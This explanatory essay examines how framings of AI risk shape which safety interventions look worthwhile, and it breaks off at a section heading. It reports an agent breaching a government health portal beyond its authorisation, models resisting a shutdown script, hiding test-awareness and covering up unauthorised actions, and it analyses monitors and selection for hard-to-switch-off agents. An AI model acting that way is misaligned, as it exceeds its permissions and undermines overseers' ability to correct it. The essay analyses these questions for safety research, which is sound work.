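# How the Framing of AI Risk Shapes Which Safety Interventions Look Valuable

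## What a framing of AI risk is and what it can change

People who worry about advanced AI often agree that something could go badly wrong but disagree about what. Some describe the danger as machines with the wrong goals. Others describe a race in which careless developers beat careful ones, or a future in which people can no longer direct or stop the systems they have built. Each of these is a framing, a way of describing a risk that presents certain causes, and so certain remedies, as the ones that matter. Money, researchers and political attention are scarce, and someone who thinks the problem is the machines' goals will allocate them differently from someone who thinks it is competition between developers.

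### One breach and three questions about it

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. OpenAI was training and testing the model internally and did not intend to release it. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. The agent's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but it had difficulty finding them and then took actions that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

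According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. It emailed the notice on 10 September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at the responsible agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on messages the government released to parliament. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have handled its response better.

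One reader of this story will ask what the agent was pursuing. Nobody had told it to break into anything. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figure the whole time, and Information Age reports that it had tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. This reader will blame the training for producing a model that kept pursuing an answer and did not treat a lack of permission as a reason to stop. On this view, the remedy is better training, plus some way of inspecting the model's internals to check whether the training worked.

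Another reader will ask why the company ran an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and why it waited a month to tell the people whose system the model had entered. Stone relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about poor monitoring of tests months before a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that their warnings went unheeded. The reader may also ask whether rivalry with other AI companies played a part. That remains an open question, since an overstretched team or carelessness could have led to the same events. But if rivalry did contribute, fixing this one model would change little, because the next company under the same pressure would take the same shortcuts. The remedy would have to be a rule that binds all of them.

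A third reader asks why an experimental system had a live route to a foreign government's servers and why nobody stopped it, and cares little about the agent's goals or the company's reasoning. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This reader wants the connection cut, the runs monitored as they happen, and someone with the authority and means to halt them.

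OpenAI and the Australian government responded differently. The changes that Gibson lists at OpenAI (more network restrictions, wider monitoring, controls on live internet access) are those the third reader would have chosen. The government mainly chose rules for companies. It plans to introduce a safety regulator and financial penalties, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and to set standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. Rules that apply to every company suit the second reader because they reduce the advantage of skimping on safety. The plan also includes security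 controls, which the third reader wants, and a duty to report "misaligned behavior", a term the first reader would use.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects of the breach were minor but called the incident serious because of what might happen in other areas. That is reasonable, and framing influences this kind of judgment because a minor event matters mostly as an early case of something larger. The three readers disagree about what that larger thing is.

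### Three kinds of framing

The word "framing" covers at least three different things, and arguments about AI slide between them.

In the narrowest sense, two framings are different descriptions of the same facts. The standard demonstration comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, but 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody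 would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

Both descriptions of the disease programmes give the same outcomes, since saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die. Anyone who would pick the certain programme under one description and the gamble under the other is therefore inconsistent, whatever the right choice is. Tversky and Kahneman found such reversals in choices about money too, some with real payments. The Medicare timeline can also be framed in two ways. The 84 days between the breach and the email divide into the days before OpenAI knew and the days after, so either share implies the other. Saying that nearly two-thirds of the time passed before OpenAI knew makes the problem sound like one of detection, while saying that just over a third passed afterwards makes it sound like one of candour.

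Studies of news and politics often use "framing" in a looser sense, to mean presenting the same facts with different emphasis. Media scholars usually start from Robert Entman's 1993 definition, set out in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them stand out in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a reading of its causes, a moral judgement and a recommended treatment. A text can promote a remedy this way without stating anything false, by drawing more attention to some facts than to others.

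Stone describes shifting emphasis while looking into the breach. Stone first asked how a company had lost control of its own software, then what the company owed the people who had to deal with the result, and by the end of the piece Stone argues for a legal duty to disclose. The facts about the agent had moved to the background, and a demand about the company's conduct had replaced one about the agent's design.

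The third sense, in which two framings make different claims about what causes what, is the one that causes trouble. "The breach happened because the model had learned to disregard limits" and "the breach happened because the company was in a hurry" may both be true, since most events have several causes and removing any one of them might have prevented the event. But people usually mean something stronger: that the breach would not have happened without the cause they name, or that removing only the other cause would not have prevented it. These claims can be wrong, and someone could test them, at least in principle, by running a differently trained model with the same access, or the same model at a company with no rivals.

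A rough way to tell whether two descriptions of AI risk differ in wording, emphasis or factual claims is to ask whether one person could believe both. If believing one already commits a person to the other, they differ in wording. If a person could believe both but might think of only one, they differ in emphasis. If accepting one means giving up part of the other, they differ in their factual claims.

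A single word can carry more than one kind of framing. OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed government sites in ways they were not authorised to. A wire story carried by ABC News described a "rogue" agent infiltrating them. The second description is more emotive, and "rogue" also hints that the fault lay in the agent and its disposition. A reader who picks up that hint accepts a causal claim without any argument for it.

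The main framings of AI risk combine a choice of emphasis with claims about causes. Some of the disagreement is only about whether to emphasize bad goals or competition, which are compatible explanations because a race between companies could produce AI systems with bad goals. But people also make incompatible claims about causes. One person holds that most of the danger would vanish if developers could reliably give AI systems the goals they intended, while another holds that most of it would remain because companies and states would still be racing.

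A person who changes priorities after hearing a new framing of the disease problem is making a mistake, because the new framing adds no information. With AI risk, such a change may be a mistake or may be reasonable. The new framing may have persuaded the person of a claim about causes or drawn attention to something they had neglected. Whether the change is reasonable then depends on whether the claim is true or the neglected thing deserved attention. Experiments that show people different metaphors or messages about AI can measure how much opinions change, but not whether they should have changed.

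Knowing the cause of a failure also doesn't determine which remedy to choose. Suppose the first reader is right that the Medicare breach came from a flaw in what the model had learned. Cutting off the model's internet access would still have prevented the breach, and might have taken much less money or effort than finding the flaw. The value of a remedy depends on its tractability, meaning how much risk an extra unit of money or effort removes, and a correct diagnosis is not enough to estimate that.

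### The three framings of AI risk

In the goal-and-power framing, the risk is that capable AI systems pursue goals we did not intend and seek power to achieve them. Power helps with almost any goal, so the worry covers systems with odd or trivial goals as well as hostile ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has laid out the argument premise by premise.

In the selection framing, the risk is that competition spreads the AI systems and practices that win, whether or not they are good for people. As in natural selection or a market, whatever gets copied, bought or funded becomes common. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI system having goals.

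The loss-of-control framing defines the risk by its outcome, which is that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. It leaves open the cause, which could be hostile machines, dependence on AI, haste, or a series of small delegations that nobody can reverse.

The most extreme outcome in all three framings is disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to influence its own future. A three-month delay in reporting a breached statistics portal falls far short of that. The framings differ on how disempowerment could happen, and therefore on where to intervene to prevent it.

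### What people propose to do

An intervention is anything people do to lower the risk, from a research programme to a treaty. Six kinds come up constantly:

- Alignment is making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. An aligned agent that could not find the spending figure would have said so and stopped.
- Interpretability is research that tries to read what a model is computing from its internal activity. With good enough tools, a researcher might see that a model was about to go around a restriction, or learn why it had.
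- Oversight is watching what AI systems do, with the power to correct or stop them. Both halves are necessary. A perfect log that nobody reads for 54 days is a record, and comes too late to stop anything.
- Containment is limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. Running tests without a live internet connection is a simple case.
- Governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Australia's planned regulator belongs here.
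- Competition policy means rules and agreements that change how companies or states compete. Some of it limits rivalry, for example an agreement among developers to slow down together. Some of it limits concentration, for example a rule against one company buying up the others. These can pull in opposite directions, so anyone who recommends competition policy has to say which they mean.

Developers apply the first four of the six interventions to or around their own systems. The other two, governance and competition policy, are mostly ways of getting developers to do those things or making it easier for them. The Australian standards, for example, would use governance to support containment by requiring companies to maintain security controls. People with quite different framings can therefore support the same law, so a person's support for a law is weak evidence of which framing they hold.

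### Why some authors avoid "goals" and "power"

The goal-and-power framing is the one most people know. Some writers who are equally alarmed prefer to describe the risk without the words "goal" and "power" because people dispute both.

The word "goal", for example, has a thin sense and a thick one. A system has a goal in the thin sense if it keeps steering towards some result and finds another route when it meets an obstacle. The Medicare agent fits this well enough, since when it couldn't get one agency's data, it tried another's. A goal in the thick sense is a lasting representation of an outcome inside the system that guides its plans from one situation to the next. It is far less clear whether the agent had one of these. OpenAI had assigned the task, and the aim of finding a figure on skin medicines may not have lasted in the model after the task ended. Someone using the thick sense can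 dismiss the incident as irrelevant to AI goals, while someone using the thin sense calls it a textbook case, even though they may agree about every event.

"Power" is ambiguous in much the same way. An agent with unauthorised access to a government server gained power in the sense that it could do more than before, but not in the sense of authority over people, which it neither gained nor showed any sign of seeking.

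An author can avoid these arguments. In selection terms, if developers keep the models that complete the most tasks, and bypassing restrictions helps models complete more tasks, then models that bypass restrictions will become common, whether or not they have goals. In loss-of-control terms, for 54 days OpenAI could not correct what its agent had done because it did not know about it, and this is true however one defines a goal. A sceptic who dismisses talk of "what the AI wants" may accept either statement.

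However, the restatement loses a prediction about resistance to shutdown. A system with a goal in the thick sense has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off, and it has more ways to resist as it becomes more capable. There is much less reason to expect this of a system that has only picked up a habit of working around obstacles. An author who drops the word "goal" to avoid a quarrel therefore also loses one of the main reasons to think that containment that works on today's systems might fail on later ones.

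## The goal-and-power framing and the case for alignment and interpretability research

Resistance to shutdown is one step in a longer argument that AI systems with the wrong goals could permanently take power from people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides that argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. The catastrophe requires all six to be true, so each premise is a possible place to intervene.

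### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining or keeping power would affect those plans.

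All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The one-word labels are not Carlsmith's.

- Feasibility, 65 percent: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
- Incentives, 80 percent: there are strong incentives to build them.
- Difficulty, 40 percent: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
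- Damage, 65 percent: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Scale, 40 percent: the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- Catastrophe, 95 percent: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

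The probabilities for feasibility and incentives multiply to 52 percent. Multiplying by difficulty lowers that to about 21 percent, damage to 13.5, scale to 5.4 and catastrophe to 5.1, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. His notes on the change include only the new total, but someone who is certain that APS systems will arrive and that there will be incentives to build them gets close to it, at 9.9 percent, without changing the other numbers.

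Carlsmith asked readers to treat his figures as very rough. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also worried about a framing effect: people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the overall probability. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and again as a case for expecting things to go well, and kept his own numbers consistent across the versions.

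### What would make each premise false

Carlsmith set aside the question of which interventions are available and how they compare. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferred, mostly from his reasons for doubting each premise.

| Premise | Probability | What would make it false | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | Nobody can get the chips or the permission to build APS systems | Governance, up to an international halt |
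| Incentives | 80% | Narrower systems do the valuable work as well, or the law makes APS systems a bad investment | Governance, competition policy, research on narrower systems |
| Difficulty | 40% | Safe systems are about as easy to build as dangerous ones, or developers can tell them apart before release | Alignment, interpretability |
| Damage | 65% | Developers respond to early failures and hold back doubtful systems | Governance and oversight, with help from alignment |
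| Scale | 40% | People notice the power-seeking and can still stop it | Oversight, containment, governance |
| Catastrophe | 95% | The systems that take over go on to create a good future | None of the usual ones, though partly successful alignment might help |

Alignment research mainly addresses the premise that safe APS systems are harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. If developers could reliably give a system the objectives they intended, a safe system would be little harder to build than a dangerous one. Interpretability research bears on whether dangerous systems look attractive to deploy. A developer who could see that a model was only pretending to share its designers' aims would have much less reason to release it.

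Even under this framing, other interventions compete with technical research. Carlsmith's test in this premise is whether a system seeks power in the situations it will actually encounter, which is a lower bar than never seeking it in any physically possible situation. Whether a system passes depends on its capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives, so monitoring and physical limits can help. Liability can also help by making a doubtful system more expensive to release.

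The risk of damage comes largely from people's decisions. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems and the others to feel pressure to follow or fall behind. A safe design doesn't relieve that pressure if it performs worse or costs more (researchers call the extra cost an alignment tax). Relieving it requires either technical work to make the safe design competitive or governments to make every developer use it.

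How much harm AI failures cause depends on whether people can correct them. Carlsmith thinks people may well contain a series of increasingly severe failures, and that each could lead to recalls, new laws or even bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. Correction could fail if capabilities rise too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes, or if systems behave well after release until seizing power is worth the risk of being caught. Better alignment would reduce the number of such cases, but someone would still have to watch for the rest.

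Since the total is a product, halving the probability of any one premise halves the risk. Cutting either difficulty or scale from 40 to 20 percent lowers the total from about 5.1 percent to 2.6. A cut of ten percentage points matters more when the starting probability is lower, so it removes a quarter of the risk if applied to difficulty but an eighth if applied to incentives. However, some premises take more effort to lower than others. The goal-and-power framing is a reason to put technical research first only if difficulty, and the technical part of damage, are the easiest premises to change. Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better if researchers could align a system with its designers' intentions, though others doubt that this would be enough.

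### MIRI's move from alignment research to a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, began with technical research on alignment. It started shifting towards policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. MIRI still thinks the danger comes from AI systems' goals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for its governance team, sets out the reasoning.

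Barnett and Scher expect AI to surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. They argue that the field has little understanding of how its systems work, no robust means of steering them, and no idea how to ensure that their goals are compatible with human survival. If developers build superhuman AI under these conditions, Barnett and Scher expect it to disempower humanity in pursuit of its own goals, and probably to cause human extinction. (They call this outcome "loss of control", but their definition specifies the cause, so it belongs to the goal-and-power framing.) Learning enough to proceed safely could take decades, and hiring more alignment researchers doesn't give the world that time.

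MIRI proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and stop it on demand. A "Halt" would follow, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field can justify confidence that it is safe to resume. Controlling specialised chips is one of the main ways to enforce this, since training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. In Carlsmith's terms, MIRI treats difficulty as close to certain for the systems that may arrive soon, and as nearly impossible to change before they do, so it tries to make them less feasible to build.

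Barnett and Scher compare the halt with three alternatives. In the first, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of it worldwide. In the second, companies continue much as they do now under light regulation. In the third, states slow each other down by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They rate the risk from misaligned AI as low under the halt, medium under mutual sabotage and high under the other two.

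The low rating assumes that the halt has happened, and Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. A fair comparison with alignment research has to account for the chance that the halt never happens. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change, but he also thought that sufficiently frightening failures could lead to bans that now seem out of the question. Barnett and Scher partly address the difficulty by arguing that an off switch would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability, so governments that don't share MIRI's fears about AI systems' goals might still want one.

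A halt doesn't remove the need for alignment either. Barnett and Scher call it an incomplete strategy, and its purpose is to give a more mature field time to develop the technology carefully. MIRI now wants to stop development before solving alignment.

People who think alignment is tractable start from existing models. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". If training can already achieve that much, it seems that effort can make alignment less difficult. Carlsmith is also hopeful because penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, ordinary testing should expose many problems before release, and developers have their own reasons not to deploy a system that might turn on them. He put the chance that safe systems would prove much harder to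 build at 40 percent, so he thought it more likely that they would not.

Hubinger is still very worried about future models, and wrote the post to explain why. So a person can be pleased with today's models and still share much of MIRI's concern. The disagreement is over whether methods that work on these models will work on systems more capable than the people checking them, and whether researchers can find out in time. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great to anyone who thinks the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, while anyone who thinks they go well beyond that will find that "things look rather grim for everyone."

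If alignment is tractable but needs ten years of work, and dangerous systems arrive in three, then slowing down is very valuable even if one is optimistic about the research. Anthropic invests heavily in alignment, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also refers to a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coordination on the pace of frontier development. MIRI and Anthropic both worry about misaligned goals and see value in slowing down, but they differ on how much research can achieve without a slowdown.

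### Anthropic's change of interpretability priorities

The dispute would be easier to settle if people could read a system's goals directly instead of inferring them from its behaviour. For years, the main project of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components combine to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that this was no longer the team's main focus. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this work involves catching misaligned behaviour that a model's written output doesn't reveal and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues some basic research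 on how models reason and generalise.

Google DeepMind's team made this turn before Anthropic did. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, described how the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could tackle directly.

One reason for Anthropic's change is that an easier way to monitor models may be becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. But according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions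 they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier than explaining the whole mechanism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A language model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn those numbers into a written description and another copy to turn the description back into numbers. They reward the pair for closely matching the original numbers, so an uninformative description scores badly.

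When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was in a test and did not say so. Under the goal-and-power framing, such cases are important to find because a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every behavioural test. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description might help to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

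Anthropic now runs production monitors built on text-based tools of this kind. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Simpler tools have a similarly mixed record. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons, the units that make up a network, were useful for safety work without any extra training. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a classifier might be the better choice for someone who only wants a filter. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which aims to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. It would be hard to tell from behavioural tests alone whether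 alignment training sometimes hides bad goals in the same way.

A full account of a model's mechanisms would have directly weakened Carlsmith's difficulty premise, because developers could have checked a system's objectives before release and predicted its behavior in untested situations. An imperfect monitor weakens that premise less. It can still make some dangerous systems look unattractive to deploy, but more of its value now lies in limiting damage and scale after release. There it serves as oversight and depends on someone acting on the alarm.

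MIRI could fairly cite the update to support its pessimism, because Anthropic has given lower priority to the research most likely to justify confidence in a superhuman system's goals. But the update is poor evidence for abandoning interpretability, since partial tools are already useful and become more valuable as models' written reasoning becomes less reliable. It is less clear how long these tools will keep working. Carlsmith counts resisting or manipulating attempts at monitoring as a form of power-seeking, so the systems that most need monitoring would also have the most reason to defeat it.

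### What changes if "misaligned" or "power-seeking" means less

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If an AI built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, that is incompetence, since the system was trying to do what its designers wanted. But Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of when to blame the objectives and when to blame something else. A critic can therefore object that the whole argument rests on terms that nobody has defined precisely. Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and speak of unintended behaviour, or simply of catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source.

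That would make the argument easier to accept but would weaken it as a case for alignment research. Disasters caused by a blunder or a careless instruction would count, and better testing or tighter limits on access might prevent them with fewer resources than research on goals. Containment would also be more likely to work against a hazard that has no aims. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

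The evidence for misaligned goals is also uneven, which affects what to fund. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, distinguished two ways a system might acquire such goals. One is specification gaming, in which a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from the one they meant. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, and the agent circled endlessly because that earned more points than finishing. Hadshar found strong evidence that specification gaming happens, but none that it would become catastrophic.

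In goal misgeneralisation, a system's goal matches the intended one during training but diverges after release. The error isn't visible until circumstances change, so reading a model's internals would be most useful here. This was the best argument for interpretability research in 2023, but the evidence for it was among the weakest. Hadshar found few examples of goal misgeneralisation, all of them open to interpretation and harmless in themselves.

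Hadshar also knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking and misleading people about a system's goals, so some of the incidents that Lindsey mentions may now qualify. They qualify only if the models' objectives caused them, which root-cause investigations are meant to determine. Interpretability could in this way supply some of the rigour that Carlsmith's definition lacks.

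One way to weaken the term "power-seeking" is to widen it to cover any gain in options, a reading that Carlsmith mentions. Power-seeking is then common, but most of it would not come close to disempowering humanity, and access controls would deal with much of it.

One can also doubt that bad goals lead to power-seeking at all. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. The system is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it isn't trying to acquire more computers or resist repair. Carlsmith expects that more sophisticated planners with bad objectives will usually seek power, since power helps with most objectives, but he presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. If training can break the link, researchers can leave some flaws in a system's goals and concentrate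 on the narrower job of preventing power-seeking. Carlsmith thinks this might be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could recognise as useful.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions one part of that link, the claim that AI systems would resist being switched off even as their actions led to existential catastrophe. Staying switched on helps with many individual goals, but a system may have several goals at once, and some, such as respect for human preferences, could give it reason to shut down. A catastrophe would also seriously set back many goals. Thorstad argues that to infer such resistance from the usefulness of survival, one must show what the system's goals are and how it weighs them.

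Experiments don't yet fill the gap. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the script between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, so much of it looks like confusion about which instruction took priority. The task also gave the models little reason to avoid shutdown except to finish the maths, so the results are weak evidence about systems with lasting goals of their own.

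The cause of shutdown resistance affects which safeguards are worth funding. Thorstad argues that some technical fixes impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, which developers under competitive pressure would be reluctant to accept. If resistance comes mostly from unclear instructions, clear shutdown procedures and people ready to use them are a better investment. If it grows with capability and persists despite clear instructions, the technical fixes may be worth the lost performance, and no one should rely on a shutdown procedure that depends on the system's cooperation.

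## The selection framing and the case for governance and competition policy

A developer who accepts a safety tax may lose customers to one who doesn't, and the selection framing starts from that pressure. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, turned it into an evolutionary argument. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be ones that advance themselves at people's expense, even if some developers learn to build safe ones.

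### How Hendrycks gets from competition to selfish systems

Natural selection doesn't need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, and any population that meets them will evolve:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. They vary because companies, armies and private users want different things and adapt their systems accordingly. He doubts that a single system will get so far ahead that it has no rivals, which would leave no variation for selection to act on. Retention is easy to satisfy because developers modify earlier models, and even when they train one from scratch they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Traits can also spread without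 reproduction when developers copy each other, as rival companies did with the features of Google's Chrome browser. Fitness means only the rate at which a system spreads, and cheaper or more accurate systems will tend to win more users.

Hendrycks's second claim is that selection favours selfish systems. By "selfish" he means behaviour that increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the behaviour is intentional. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that bears no malice towards the ants it infects but makes them climb blades of grass, where grazing animals will eat them.

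Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is very broad. He says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish, and so is one that deceives its owner to avoid being replaced. Selection could therefore favour selfishness without favouring anything catastrophic. The argument depends on the particular traits he expects to spread.

One such trait is weak constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus a few illegal ones. It may seldom use those, but it does better when breaking the law pays. Another trait is being hard to switch off, since people will more often remove systems that are easy to remove. Systems that merely look useful can spread as well as useful ones. Power helps too, because an agent with more resources can do more for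 its owner, who then has a reason to let it keep them.

Meanwhile, Hendrycks expects people to check less. If a company's AI has run good advertising campaigns for a year, reviewing each one will look like a waste of money, and companies that insist on it will fall behind. (A separate argument, about gradual disempowerment, concerns whether this could disempower people even if every system did as it was told.) At the last step Hendrycks returns to the goal-and-power framing, arguing that selfish systems would be catastrophic because they could be clever enough to anticipate and defeat attempts to contain them. Selection is a reason to expect such systems and to think that fixing one company's training won't get rid of them.

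As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with AlphaZero, which taught itself the game two decades later. AlphaZero was far stronger and more versatile, but also far harder to explain than Deep Blue, whose rules people could read. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance. It is much weaker evidence about selfishness, because an opaque system can still be obedient. Hubinger's judgement that most current models are "pretty well aligned" also counts somewhat against a steady decline in safety.

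### A variant that starts at 1 percent

Hendrycks says that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. His argument is verbal, but a simple example, which is not his, gives a rough sense of how fast this could happen.

Suppose that two variants of an AI agent share a market, and that the one with weaker constraints has 1 percent of deployments. In each round, as buyers and developers decide what to run next, it grows 5 percent faster than its rival. The ratio of the weak variant to the strong one starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.05 every round, so after *n* rounds it is

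(1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

The weak variant has half the market when this ratio reaches 1, which means that 1.05ⁿ = 99. Solving for *n* gives ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94.2, so it passes half in round 95. Other starting points give other waits:

| Starting share | Growth advantage per round | Rounds to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 26 |
| 1% | 5% | 95 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 187 |
| 1% | 1% | 462 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 142 |
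| 1% | none | never |

The growth is easy to miss at first. With a 5 percent advantage, the weak variant's market share rises by about 0.05 percentage points in the first round and reaches only about 10 percent after 50 rounds. A regulator who waits until such systems are common will have used more than half of the available time.

The starting share of careless deployments matters little compared with their growth advantage. If nine in ten of them switched to strong constraints, the rest would start at 0.1 percent and take only 47 more rounds to reach half. Cutting the growth advantage from 5 percent to 1 percent would instead add 367 rounds. This arithmetic underlies Hendrycks's claim that one developer's success at safety doesn't end the risk. A careful developer with 99 percent of the market would still eventually lose it if careless rivals kept their growth advantage.

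The result depends heavily on that proviso. The example holds the advantage fixed for hundreds of rounds while nobody reacts. Real buyers and governments do react, and the case for governance is mostly about getting them to react in ways that change the growth rates.

### How liability, standards and agreements shrink the advantage

Hendrycks imagines an agent that will risk breaking the law whenever the fines do not exceed the profits. Liability changes this calculation. If a shortcut earns $10 million, the fine is $50 million, and regulators catch one case in ten, the expected fine is $5 million, or half the gain. If growth is proportional to profit, losing half the gain cuts a 5 percent growth advantage to 2.5 percent and roughly doubles the time to reach half the market. If regulators catch more than one case in five, the shortcut loses money on average and the law-abiding variant becomes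 fitter.

A safety standard can do the same thing before any harm occurs, by making the careless developer pay for precautions that the careful one already takes. It works only if it raises the careless developer's costs more than the careful one's. A reporting requirement that costs every developer the same amount leaves the difference in their costs about the same, so it does little to counter selection, though it may do good in other ways.

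An agreement between developers removes the advantage only among those who sign and keep to it. Developers outside the agreement keep the advantage, which may grow if the signatories slow down. The same problem arises between countries, which is presumably why Hendrycks says that preventing the competitive struggle altogether would take "unprecedented global and economic coordination".

If regulators fine only the misconduct they detect, they give an advantage to systems whose misconduct is harder to detect. Enforcement therefore needs some way to look inside the systems.

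Hendrycks's own remedies include designing AI agents' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do, and inspecting them internally, as well as regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation. The first three are alignment, containment and interpretability. The selection framing therefore points to technical research as well as governance, but it changes what that research should aim for. Reducing the performance lost to a safe design from 5 percent to 1 percent might do as much as a liability rule that takes away four-fifths of the careless developer's gain, and it would not require inspectors. Someone who holds this framing should ask whether a developer who doesn't care about safety would still use a given alignment technique.

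### Cowen's objection that people choose which systems to keep

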